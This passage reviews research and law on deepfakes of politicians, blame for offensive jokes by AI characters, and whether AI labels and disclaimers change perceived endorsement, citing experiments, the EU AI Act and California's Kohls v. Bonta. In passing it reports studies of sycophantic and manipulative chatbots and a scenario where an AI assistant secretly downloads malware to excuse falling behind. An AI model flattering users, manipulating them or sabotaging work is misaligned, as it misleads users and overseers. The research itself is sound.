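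Viewers may also reject the footage but accept its portrait of the person. Credibility questions cover whether a post is authentic or factually correct. A viewer can answer "no" to both and still think the clip captures what the politician believes. People infer a speaker's attitudes even from a speech they know someone else assigned. Similarly, a viewer who notices the AI label on the Talarico ad could still think Talarico is proud of his old posts.

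Pelosi's supporters probably did not think the fake captured her real opinion of the riot, so an unpleasant association may better explain its effect on them. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that people who see a public figure do something bad may keep their negative feelings even after recognising the video as synthetic. This fits the finding that a second viewing hurt Pelosi more without increasing belief in the clip.

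As with the sleeper effect, viewers may also remember a clip for longer than their reasons for doubting it. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for the way people work out where a memory came from. *Face/Off*, a study of deepfakes in films, describes this as inference, which can go wrong. In the Irish experiment, some participants may have mistaken a picture they had just seen for a memory of earlier news coverage.

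But forgetting cannot explain harm that appears minutes after people watch a clip. The damage to Pelosi and Buma also shrank over the week, whereas a sleeper effect would have made it grow.

### Older deepfakes and those of 2026

Most of these experiments used clips that look and sound worse than what campaigns can now produce. The Warren deepfakes date from 2020. The Pelosi and Buma deepfakes used voice actors and had small visual glitches, and the von der Leyen deepfake was made with an imitator and a phone app from 2023. By comparison, Farid called Talarico's copied face and voice "hyper-realistic" and noticed only a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

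Better tools should make fakes more credible. The paid service in Ireland produced more false memories than the free tools, and Weikmann and colleagues cite experiments in which people found high-quality deepfakes as credible as genuine videos. The low credibility scores from 2021 and 2023 therefore probably underestimate how credible a polished clip would be in 2026.

Technical quality is only one of the clues, however. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out deepfakes from a feed of eight news videos. Only 21% correctly identified a fake Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% recognised a fake in which Trump announced his resignation. Sharper video would not make the resignation much more plausible. Kimmel mocking Trump is closer to the Clinton clip, because viewers expect Kimmel to say such things.

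It is harder to predict how better tools will affect reputations, since more believable fakes have not reliably done more damage. A more convincing fake of an outrageous remark could do much more harm, because more people would believe it. Greater realism may matter little for remarks that viewers already half expect. The damage could also last longer in an election than in an experiment. Participants saw the Pelosi clip once or twice and the damage mostly faded, but campaigns can repeat an ad for weeks. By 11 October 2026, campaigns had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated ads, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures reported by Solender.

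None of the experiments tested the combination in the Talarico ad, which paired his real posts with invented remarks approving of them. Researchers could show one group screenshots of the posts, a second group a synthetic Talarico reading them without comment, and a third group the same reading with "So true" and the other remarks. They would then ask everyone whether Talarico wrote the posts, whether he still agrees with them and whether he is proud of them. Comparing the first two groups would show what the face and voice add, and comparing the last two would show what the invented remarks add.

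Viewers in 2026 have also seen more deepfakes than those in 2020, which may make them doubt real footage too. Barari and colleagues included a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal to the Russian president. Half of the Republicans but only 20% of the Democrats thought it was authentic. When a politician really has said something damaging, supporters may therefore be ready to believe the recording was AI-generated.

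## Who is blamed when an artificial character says something offensive?

James Talarico can deny saying words that a campaign falsely attributes to him, but an invented character has no real person behind it to issue a denial. If the character says something offensive, the audience may blame the software, the company that built it, the organisation that presented it to the public, or a user who prompted it.

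People may react less strongly to an offensive joke from a machine than from a human, although the direct evidence is one small experiment from 2016. But in studies of harmful AI behaviour, people readily blame developers and the organisations that use their systems, even when they also blame the machine. Most of these studies measured only blame, not whether people thought the company agreed with the statement.

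### Racist and sexist jokes from a robot

In *Types of humor that robots can play*, Tay, Low and colleagues (2016) had an actor perform racist and sexist jokes, as well as jokes about sex and the human condition that disparaged nobody. A robot copied the actor's performance. The researchers randomly assigned 58 university students to watch the robot or the actor. Students who watched the robot were less disgusted by the disparaging jokes than those who watched the actor, but they also found the other jokes less funny.

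Because the robot copied the actor, the experiment comes close to directly testing the effect of presentation. The students may have treated the robot as only the animator, in Goffman's sense, and so not have seen it as a bigot. Or the robot may have dulled their reactions to comedy in general, since they also found its harmless jokes less funny. The experiment is too small to support much confidence in either explanation. People in 2026 are also far more used to machines that talk, so a robot comedian may affect them differently.

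Attributing a joke to AI with a label may not have the same effect as giving the AI a robot's body. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, Bower and Steyvers (2021) showed 83 people jokes from Reddit and labelled each one as written by a human or an AI. On a scale from 0 to 5, the same human-written jokes averaged 2.83 with the human label and 2.77 with the AI label. The data were about seven times more probable if the label made no difference than if it made one. But the researchers had removed any joke that seemed sexist, racist or otherwise offensive, so they could not test whether the label softens offence.

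Outside comedy, people sometimes judge machines more leniently than humans and sometimes more harshly. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) cites research suggesting that discrimination by a human provokes more outrage than discrimination by an AI. But it also cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars for accidents more than they blamed human drivers.

### Which jokes people accept from a machine

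Two studies from 2026 used AI-written jokes. Neither included a human comedian, so they can show which jokes people accept from a machine, but not whether people tolerate more from a machine than from a human.

In *Not Human, Funnier*, 32 people watched online sets by two AI comedians. One had a short instruction to host a talk show. The other joked about being a machine, saying for example that its dreams were "404 not found". Participants rated the second comedian as funnier (4.89 versus 3.72) and warmer (4.36 versus 3.41). It also scored higher on likeability, but that difference was not statistically significant. The second comedian also had detailed instructions on comic technique and timing, which may explain some of its higher ratings.

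In group discussions afterwards, one participant said he would accept some offence from an AI, such as a routine about taking people's jobs. Participants also expressed unease about jokes that ridicule people, though their ratings did not show it. One objected to jokes about men or women as a group, and another thought that fat people might feel uncomfortable. The researchers had instructed the machine comedian to mock itself or powerful institutions and to avoid vulnerable groups, so the study did not test openly bigoted material.

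In *Humor Style Drives Laughter, Topic Shapes Acceptability* (Velentza and Bosser, 2026), a humanoid robot told eight jokes written by GPT-4 to 16 master's students in France. Four jokes were about people in the students' own group and four about French politics. Each topic had one joke in each of four styles: friendly, self-encouraging, aggressive and self-mocking. After each joke, the students marked whether it was funny and whether it was appropriate.

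A joke's topic affected how appropriate the students found it (p = 0.002) more than its style did (p = 0.043). They judged jokes appropriate about 81% of the time overall, but only about 68% of the time when the jokes were political. Aggressive jokes were among those they found most appropriate. They also found aggressive jokes funny most often, about 61% of the time, compared with 39% for self-mocking ones.

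The aggressive jokes in this experiment were closer to teasing among friends than to the racist jokes in the 2016 experiment, so the results don't show that people accept aggression from a robot in general. Before the experiment, the students had discussed which stories about one another were fit to joke about, and the people in those stories had agreed. The researchers had also kept derogatory attacks on individuals out of the political jokes. There was only one joke for each combination of topic and style, so a particularly good or bad joke could also have changed the results.

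### How people divide the blame

Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts to find out what they consider bad behaviour by AI, and showed them invented conversations with a chatbot. In one, a user who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost. The chatbot suggests that the user may be a flop and that others may find them exhausting.

Sixteen participants called the chatbot's insult bad behaviour. Some objected to the cruelty, but others complained that the chatbot had not done what the user asked, or that its concern was fake. A few saw no moral issue because they thought nobody should use an AI as a therapist. People may therefore disagree about whether a chatbot's insult is a moral offence or a product fault.

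Across the seven conversations, participants often blamed humans as well as the chatbot. Some held the programmers responsible for anything the software did. Others blamed the user for continuing to argue with it, and those with more chatbot experience often criticised the user's prompts. One participant dismissed the misuse of AI as "a people problem". The interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, because the sample was small and leaned liberal.

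Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found a similar spread of opinion about manipulative chatbots. They showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants held companies and developers, the model, or users responsible, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear. Such manipulation can be a deliberate design choice or an accidental result of training, and users usually can't tell which. Participants sometimes accepted flattery and exaggerated agreement as normal chatbot behaviour. People are less likely to miss a racist joke, but they may be just as unsure whether anyone intended it.

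Blaming the user makes sense only if the user helped to produce the remark. Someone who writes a profile for a cruel chatbot character and then provokes it has contributed to what it says. Viewers of an AI-generated sitcom don't help to produce its dialogue, so the blame can fall only on the developer, the broadcaster or the software.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested what increases blame in an earlier set of experiments, *Blaming Humans and Machines*. They asked 1,153 Americans about an AI system that had rejected a job applicant or given a hospital patient low priority. The system gave no reason, an ordinary reason such as lack of experience, or a discriminatory reason such as the applicant being a woman. In the hospital versions, the patient either received medication or died. Participants rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the organisation using it deserved.

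The table gives partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in blame that a factor explains after accounting for the other factors.

| What the researchers varied | Blame for the AI system | Blame for the developer | Blame for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given to the job applicant | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Reason given to the patient, first hospital study | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
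| Reason given to the patient, second hospital study | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Whether the patient died, first hospital study | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Whether the patient died, second hospital study | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

A discriminatory reason mainly increased blame for the developer, and a death mainly increased blame for the hospital. Neither had much effect on blame for the AI system, which depended on whether participants thought it made sense to blame software. A statistical model that included participants' explanations accounted for about 44% of the variation in blame for the AI system, compared with 3% for a model without them.

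Participants who emphasised the machine's role blamed it about 1.8 points more on the seven-point scale, other things being equal, and also blamed the developer about 0.3 points more, so they did not treat blame as a fixed amount to share out. This counts against the idea that people blame a company less when they blame its machine. It does not prove that blaming a machine causes people to blame its developer, because some people may be readier to blame everyone.

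The discriminatory reason is the part of these experiments most relevant to generated characters, because it is the closest to an offensive statement. If the results carry over, a more bigoted line should increase blame for the developer more than blame for the character. But in the experiments the applicant also lost a job and some of the patients died, and people may be much less inclined to look for someone to blame when a cartoon comedian tells an offensive joke.

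### When the chatbot apologises

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between different apologies for a chatbot's mistakes. In one scenario, a woman called Alice says she enjoys solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same careers to a boy.

The chatbot then gave a bare "I'm sorry", an empathic apology that focused on the harm to Alice, or an explanation that its assumption came from stereotypes in its training data. Participants generally preferred an explanation when the chatbot made a mistake, but they preferred the empathic apology for this biased suggestion.

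The researchers measured which apology people preferred, not whom they blamed. They also describe the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal of an apology, in which the person apologising has the standing to accept blame and commits to doing better. A chatbot can express sympathy, but only the company can decide to change its training data or withdraw it from sale. A user who feels better after a character's apology might therefore still expect one from the company, particularly if the character explains that its training data were biased.

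### How one AI's behaviour affects opinions of others

People may also hold an AI's behaviour against other AI systems. In Manoli and colleagues' first experiment, about 720 Americans read about a chatbot or human assistant in an office. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, or downloaded ordinary software for its work. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely that type of assistant was to behave immorally in general.

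The sabotage raised the rating for chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and the rating for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the increases was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal and the questions were about all AIs and all humans. The sabotage still made participants think worse of AIs in general when Ezal was an AI, but had no such effect on their opinion of humans when Ezal was human.

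Participants in the second experiment judged the AI version of Ezal less harshly than the human version, even though its actions hurt its group's reputation more. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as more similar to each other than humans are. Participants had also met far more humans than AIs, so one bad example should change their opinion of humans less.

If offensive speech has the same effect, a company could lose some of its users' trust because of a competitor's character. But Ezal caused serious harm on purpose, while an audience might dismiss a single offensive line as an error. The experiments also don't show whether people would think worse of every AI or mainly of other characters from the same company.

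### What Jimmy Carr could disown

Human comedians often defend an offensive joke by separating themselves from the person they play on stage. *The joke and the joker* examines how well this works for the British comedian Jimmy Carr. In a 2021 Netflix show, Carr said that people talk about the six million Jews who died in the Holocaust but never about the thousands of Gypsies the Nazis killed, because nobody wants to talk about "the positives". A clip spread online in February 2022, and the Auschwitz Memorial and the Traveller Movement condemned the joke.

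Carr's defenders could point out that comedy audiences do not expect a performer to believe everything he says. His friend Victoria Coren Mitchell, a television presenter, wrote that he had made many jokes she wouldn't make herself but was a kind and decent man offstage. Others replied that he was the same person on stage and was making money from racist jokes.

*The joke and the joker* borrows the term *figleaf* for something that barely covers the racism in a remark. The standard example is "I am not racist but…", and a comic setting or a performer's good reputation can work the same way.

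Carr also made the defence harder for himself. He uses his own name and moves in and out of his stage persona, while some comedians stay in a character who is clearly someone else, as the American comedian Gregg Turkington does when he performs as Neil Hamburger. Straight after the joke, Carr said it was good because it was funny, edgy and educational, since schools rarely teach pupils about the Nazis' other victims. Claiming a serious purpose made it harder to excuse as just a joke. He had also introduced it as a likely "career-ender", which showed that he knew it could offend.

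The paper concludes that Carr can be held accountable for knowingly producing an offensive joke. His persona protects him much less from that criticism than from claims that he holds racist beliefs or meant to attack Roma people, which are harder to establish.

The argument is about what people can fairly blame him for. The paper illustrates it with selected comments from Twitter, YouTube and the film site IMDb, which cannot show how most viewers reacted. It also cites a 2022 British survey in which people were roughly evenly divided on whether to cancel a comedian's show for language that offends minority groups.

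### Can a developer make the same defence?

The developer of a live AI character has a better case than Carr for saying that it does not share the character's views, because it may not have seen the offensive line before the audience did. Carr performed his joke under his own name and chose to keep it in the show. Mismatch Media had this stronger case when it said that Larry Feinberg's routine did not reflect its staff's values.

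But this strengthens the part of the defence that already worked fairly well for Carr, who had more trouble disowning the decision to tell the joke. A developer makes comparable decisions when it designs a character, chooses a model and filters for it, and puts the character in front of an audience. How much the developer can disown depends on what it intended the character to do.

Suppose a company creates a bigoted comedian to mock bigots. If the character is consistent and clearly fictional, the company can attribute the offensive jokes to the persona, as Turkington could with Neil Hamburger. This defence fails if the jokes mock the wrong people. *The joke and the joker* distinguishes a joke's topic from its target, using the British sitcom *Blackadder Goes Forth*, which finds humour in the First World War without mocking the soldiers who suffered in it. A human writer can check that each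 line mocks the bigot, but a model generating jokes live may produce a line that only insults the people the bigot hates, in which case the company has broadcast an ordinary racist joke.

If the character was meant to be harmless, the company cannot say the offensive line was part of the act, but it can say the software malfunctioned, an excuse Carr did not have. According to research the paper cites, people are more likely to accept a denial when the speaker offers a plausible alternative explanation. A malfunction is plausible for an AI, but it also raises the question of why the company hadn't tested the character properly. The company may persuade people that it isn't racist by admitting that it was careless.

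A company would struggle to claim that the same line was both deliberate satire and an accident. Warning the audience that a character may say offensive things has a similar drawback to Carr's introduction, because it shows that the company foresaw the problem and went ahead anyway.

Carr also had friends who could vouch for him, but nobody can do that for a generated character, because it has no life outside the performance. The company could ask the model to explain the joke, but the answer would be more generated text, which is weak evidence of any intention behind the original line.

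Researchers do not appear to have tested how audiences respond to these defences. They could show people the same offensive routine, followed by one of three company statements saying that the character was satirical, that the software had malfunctioned or that a user had prompted the routine. They should ask separately whether people think the company agrees with the routine and how much they blame it, because the malfunction statement might make the company seem less likely to agree without reducing the blame.

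### Why less disgust need not mean less harm or blame

The students in the 2016 experiment felt less disgust when a robot told racist and sexist jokes, but this does not show that the jokes were less harmful to the people they mocked. A Roma viewer who hears a speaker call the murder of Roma people a good thing may be hurt whether or not the speaker can mean it. Other people can also repeat the joke to express their own prejudice. One commenter on a YouTube clip of Carr's routine said that the hatred of Gypsies in the other comments made it clear who enjoyed the joke.

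Weaker disgust could increase the harm. Thomas and colleagues found that angry reactions to a homophobic video made other viewers more likely to object to it, so a joke that provokes less anger may meet less resistance. It may also spread further. Suppose a human comedian's joke upsets 50 of the 100 people who see it. A cartoon version that upsets only 30% of its viewers but reaches 200 people would upset 60.

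People may feel less disgust at a machine without blaming its maker any less. Manoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When the decision caused harm, participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation. Stuart and Kneer attribute this to people looking for a human who can answer for the harm. If so, people may be lenient towards a machine partly because they think somebody else is responsible. Tay and colleagues' experiment could not have shown this, because the students rated the jokes and the performer but not the people who had programmed a robot to tell racist jokes.

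## Do labels and disclaimers remove the impression of endorsement?

A company that uses an offensive character, or a campaign that copies an opponent's face, can add a notice warning the audience not to take the words as genuine. Experiments suggest that these notices can correct specific mistakes, such as mistaking a fake video for real footage. They have less effect on what people conclude from the words, and they can make the sender look worse.

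Most of the experiments measured credibility, persuasion or willingness to share. Researchers have rarely asked whether a label changes who seems to approve of a statement.

### Which mistake each notice corrects

An audience can read and believe an accurate notice and still be wrong about who endorses a statement, because each kind of notice deals with a different mistake.

| Notice | Mistake it can correct | What it leaves open |
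|---|---|---|
| "Made with AI" | Thinking that a camera recorded the scene or that a person wrote the words | Whether anyone agrees with the words |
| "This is satire" or "This is fiction" | Thinking that the maker is sincerely stating an opinion or a fact | Whose views the work mocks |
| "This person did not say this" | Thinking that the person shown spoke the words | Whether that person holds the view anyway |

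Viewers could not tell from the AI disclosure on *Nothing, Forever* whether the show endorsed Larry Feinberg's routine. Similarly, a satire notice on *The Colbert Report* would not have shown whom Stephen Colbert was mocking.

The Talarico ad would have needed a more detailed notice than any of these, because a notice saying "Talarico did not say this" would have been true of the added remarks but misleading about his old posts.

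### Disclaimers on deepfake parodies

An AI disclaimer can also help viewers recognise a parody. In *I know it's a deepfake*, Lu and Yuan (2024) ran two experiments with 2,808 people in the United States. Participants watched deepfake parodies of politicians taking opposing positions on climate change, and some saw a disclaimer about the use of AI first. The disclaimer significantly affected how well they understood the video and whether they recognised it as a parody.

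Viewers who learn that a politician's performance is synthetic may look for another explanation for it, and parody is an obvious one. Recognising the parody should weaken the impression that the politician endorses the words, but viewers still may not know what the parodist thinks about climate change.

Lu and Yuan then traced a chain of associations from the disclaimer to viewers' opinions and intentions:

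1. The disclaimer affected comprehension and recognition of the parody.
2. Comprehension and recognition were associated with enjoyment, discounting and counterarguing.
3. Enjoyment, discounting and counterarguing had different relationships with support for climate policy and with willingness to share the video.

Only the disclaimer was randomly assigned. The later steps are correlations, so enjoying a video might have made people more willing to share it, or people who liked its politics might have been more likely both to enjoy it and to share it.

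A chain like this can also produce a small overall effect even when each step is substantial. Researchers usually estimate the effect along one route by multiplying its steps. Suppose, with invented figures in standard deviations, that a disclaimer improves comprehension by 0.4, that each unit of comprehension goes with 0.3 more discounting, and that each unit of discounting goes with 0.3 less policy support:

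0.4 × 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.036

If the disclaimer's effect through enjoyment were +0.036, average policy support would stay the same, even though the disclaimer had changed how people understood the video. A researcher who measured only policy support would conclude that everyone had ignored the disclaimer.

### Labels on misleading images

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how an image was made with labels about the harm it could do. In two preregistered experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. For most participants, the researchers added a small banner below the image.

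Every label reduced belief in the post's claims. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" reduced it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The effect of "AI-Generated" was statistically significantly different from that of "Manipulated" but not from that of "False".

The AI label reduced belief without stating that the claims were false, so participants seem to have treated the use of AI as a reason for doubt. This helped in an experiment where every post was misleading, but people who reason this way could also reject an accurate claim because somebody illustrated it with AI.

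In the second experiment, labeling the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. There was no sign that either part of the label strengthened the other's effect.

The label that mentioned only AI had almost no effect on whether participants said they would share the post. The estimated effects were −0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second, neither significant. People share images for reasons other than belief, such as humor. If frequent racist jokes make prejudice look normal, an AI label that doesn't reduce sharing may do little to prevent that.

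Wittenberg and colleagues did not ask what participants thought of the person who posted the image. They suggest that a label could change opinions of that person, depending on what people infer about the person's intentions. They also warn that labelling only some AI images could make the unlabelled ones look genuine.

In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters who issues the label. They showed 1,018 people in the Netherlands a post with an AI-generated image that supported a false claim about climate change or immigration. One image showed the Frisian Islands under water. The label attributed the warning to an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other users (as a community note). Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

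| Label | Credibility of the image | Agreement with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI system | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

All the averages were lower with a label, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.069 for credibility and 0.14 for agreement). Weikmann and colleagues concluded that the labels were ineffective overall, which is a stronger claim than their data support. The AI label reduced agreement by 0.23 points, or about 0.12 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.14 that Wittenberg and colleagues found with a much larger sample. With about 250 people in each group, the Dutch experiment could easily have missed an effect of this size.

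Community notes significantly reduced belief in the claims about immigration, from 3.31 to 2.56. They reduced the credibility of the immigration images most among participants with stronger anti-immigration attitudes, who may distrust official fact-checkers more than they distrust other users. However, the researchers tested several labels, topics and attitudes, so some differences could have appeared by chance.

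Every label in this experiment, including the one attributed to an AI system, stated that the claim was misleading. The experiment therefore did not test a plain "Made with AI" notice. Someone who sees only that notice on an offensive joke gets no such correction.

### Labels on messages and chatbots

A misleading image loses some of its value as evidence once viewers know that AI generated it. An argument for a policy does not depend on a real recording, so labeling it as AI-written may have less effect.

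In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some messages had a label attributing them to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, and others had no label. The messages changed participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much participants changed their views, how accurate they thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

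Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings in a situation where the chatbot appears to approve of the user. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict in their lives, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and morally acceptable. Throughout the eight-turn conversation, participants saw one of three banners or none:

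- **A basic notice** told them that they were talking to an AI and not a human.
- **A flattery warning** added that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong.
- **A warning about effects** also stated that this behaviour harms people's relationships and well-being.

The basic notice had no detectable effect, probably because participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Both stronger warnings made the chatbot seem less objective and less trustworthy. For example, they reduced moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations.

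None of the banners reliably changed whether participants thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The strongest warning changed willingness by −0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.09), which rules out an improvement of 0.15, the smallest the researchers considered meaningful. It changed participants' belief that they were in the right by −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02), so it might have had a small benefit there.

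The researchers came close to measuring perceived endorsement by asking participants how understood, validated, accepted and cared for the chatbot had made them feel. Neither of the stronger warnings reduced these feelings, so participants felt just as validated even when they knew that the chatbot might agree with them regardless.

One possible explanation the researchers offer is that a warning may change people's considered opinion of a chatbot without changing how the conversation feels. Another is that people may accept that a chatbot flatters other users but doubt that it is flattering them. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the chatbot's behaviour, for example by having it ask questions before taking the user's side.

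The experiment had no version in which the chatbot disagreed with participants, so it did not measure how much the flattery influenced them. It also concerned advice about the user's own behaviour, and people may find it easier to disregard a labelled cartoon character's opinion of a stranger than a chatbot's praise.

### Remembering that a clip is fake

The most direct way to correct a false attribution is to say "This person did not say this", and people can remember such a correction. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people watched videos of President Biden with labels identifying his statements as real or fake. They later correctly remembered 93.8% of the deepfakes as fake and 84.2% of the real videos as real.

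Correcting the record may not remove the impression. Clark and Lewandowsky report in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes can influence people who have received a warning. This fits the finding that fakes of Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma hurt both politicians even when viewers doubted the clips.

The lower score for real videos means that participants also made the opposite mistake, remembering some genuine statements as fake. A politician who really said something offensive could benefit if voters remember a warning about deepfakes but forget which clip it was attached to.

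### What a disclaimer costs the sender

Michigan and Florida both require disclaimers on some political ads made with AI, but only Michigan's tells viewers that the events shown didn't happen. It states that the ad has been manipulated and shows "speech or conduct that did not occur". Florida's states only that all or part of the ad was made with generative AI.

Researchers at New York University tested both wordings in 2024 and found that the disclaimers lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who had made the ad, particularly when it attacked an opponent. The two states' labels had different results, and LLRX's *Election misinformation & AI disclaimer wording* (2024) suggests that the wording may be the reason, since "manipulated" sounds like an accusation and Florida's wording is neutral.

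Viewers who think less of a candidate because of a disclaimer hold the candidate responsible for the ad, even though the words on screen are someone else's. A disclaimer may therefore clarify who approved of an attack instead of distancing the sender from it.

This penalty gives campaigns a reason to leave the label off or make it hard to see. It may also hurt honest senders more than dishonest ones. A campaign that discloses a harmless AI-generated background could lose support, while an anonymous account that posts an unlabelled fake has no reputation to lose.

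A company that runs an AI comedian could face a similar problem. If it adds "This character's views are not ours", some viewers may believe the disclaimer and others may wonder why the company is broadcasting those views. Researchers could test this by comparing the disclaimer with an AI notice, a satire notice and no notice.

### Satire and fiction under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has a lighter disclosure rule for satire and fiction. Organisations and professionals who publish a deepfake generally have to disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they only have to disclose that the work contains such material, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and does not cover people who use AI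 for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

The rule covers only deepfakes, which the Act defines as image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A synthetic Jimmy Kimmel fits that definition, but a blocky cartoon comedian like Larry Feinberg probably doesn't. A separate duty covers AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

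People could disagree about whether a work is "evidently" satirical. The lighter rule appears to depend only on whether people can see that a work is satire, not on whether they agree about its target. The fake Kimmel monologues contained few jokes and imitated his real show, so their makers would struggle to argue that the monologues were evidently satirical.

A publisher can comply with Article 50 by disclosing only that AI was used, without explaining that the person never said the words or whom the satire mocks. This notice can stop viewers from mistaking a parody for a recording, but it does little to show them whose opinion the parody expresses.

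The Act also requires companies that build generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Anthropic's decision to watermark its models' text caused a dispute in August 2026. Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that the law addresses a threat that never really materialised and places the heaviest burden on people who use AI properly. Readers can't see this kind of watermark, so it can affect what they think of a statement only if a platform or browser detects it and displays a label.

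### Campaign deepfakes in the United States

American rules on AI in elections vary by state. Shapanka wrote in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* in September 2026 that there were no federal rules and no consensus among the states. Some state laws have also failed in court. That month, Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused under Montana's new law on election deepfakes. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that she found the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

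The main case about labels on parody comes from California. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris, then the vice president. An AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, but California governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

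On 17 September 2024, Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and others later sued too, and the court combined their cases with his.

AB 2839 let anyone who received a prohibited deepfake sue over it. It covered realistic fakes that were likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election, among other material. A satirist could publish such a fake legally only with a notice saying it had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". The law also set a minimum size for the notice's text.

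Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) on 29 August 2025. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but found that the law restricted far more speech than necessary. It penalised only fakes that might harm a candidate, not those that might help one. He also found the law too vague, because the same video could offend some voters and attract others. When Mendez asked whether the law covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer did not take a position.

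California argued that exempting labelled satire protected humorists. Mendez replied that forcing them to add a label itself restricted speech, and that this label would fill the whole screen in many videos. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke".

He did not assume that everyone recognises parody. People had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and California had said that a voter could have believed the Harris video. A label could correct such mistakes, but one small enough to leave the joke intact may be too small for viewers to notice. Some of Wittenberg and colleagues' participants missed a banner directly below the image, and Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, missed the faint notice on the Talarico ad.

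Lu and Yuan's experiments placed the disclaimer before the parody instead of on top of it, which suggests a possible compromise. This leaves the picture clear, but anyone who cuts the opening before reposting the clip also removes the notice. The ruling did not rest on any experiment comparing how funny people found the videos with and without a label, so it is still unclear how much an opening notice would spoil a joke.

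Mendez also considered removing only the size requirement from the label rule. He rejected this because the remaining rule would single out satire and parody for labels but not require them on material meant to deceive, which was probably more harmful.

As a less restrictive alternative, he suggested fact-checking and systems such as Community Notes, which lets users of the social media platform X add context to misleading posts. The Dutch experiment only partly supports this, since community notes worked for false claims about immigration but not for those about climate change. The experiment also didn't test satire, where a note might have to explain the joke as well as correct the facts.

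AB 2655 instead required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. It exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, but defined neither term. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for opponents of the law, argues that platforms cannot apply the exemption reliably. A moderator would have to decide within 36 hours whether a reported video was satire, and Newsom's reaction to the Harris video shows that a parody label doesn't settle that question. The platform could be sued for leaving a video up but would face no penalty for removing too much, so it would have reason to remove satire in doubtful cases.

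Mendez blocked AB 2655 in August 2025, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He therefore did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. California appealed in September 2025. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute still listed the case as open in August 2026, and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

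In the meantime, California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against online platforms. That agreement will end if the appeals court overturns the Section 230 ruling, and the courts would then have to decide whether the law violates the right to free speech. The appeal concerns only AB 2655, so Mendez's order against AB 2839 and its parody label remains in place.
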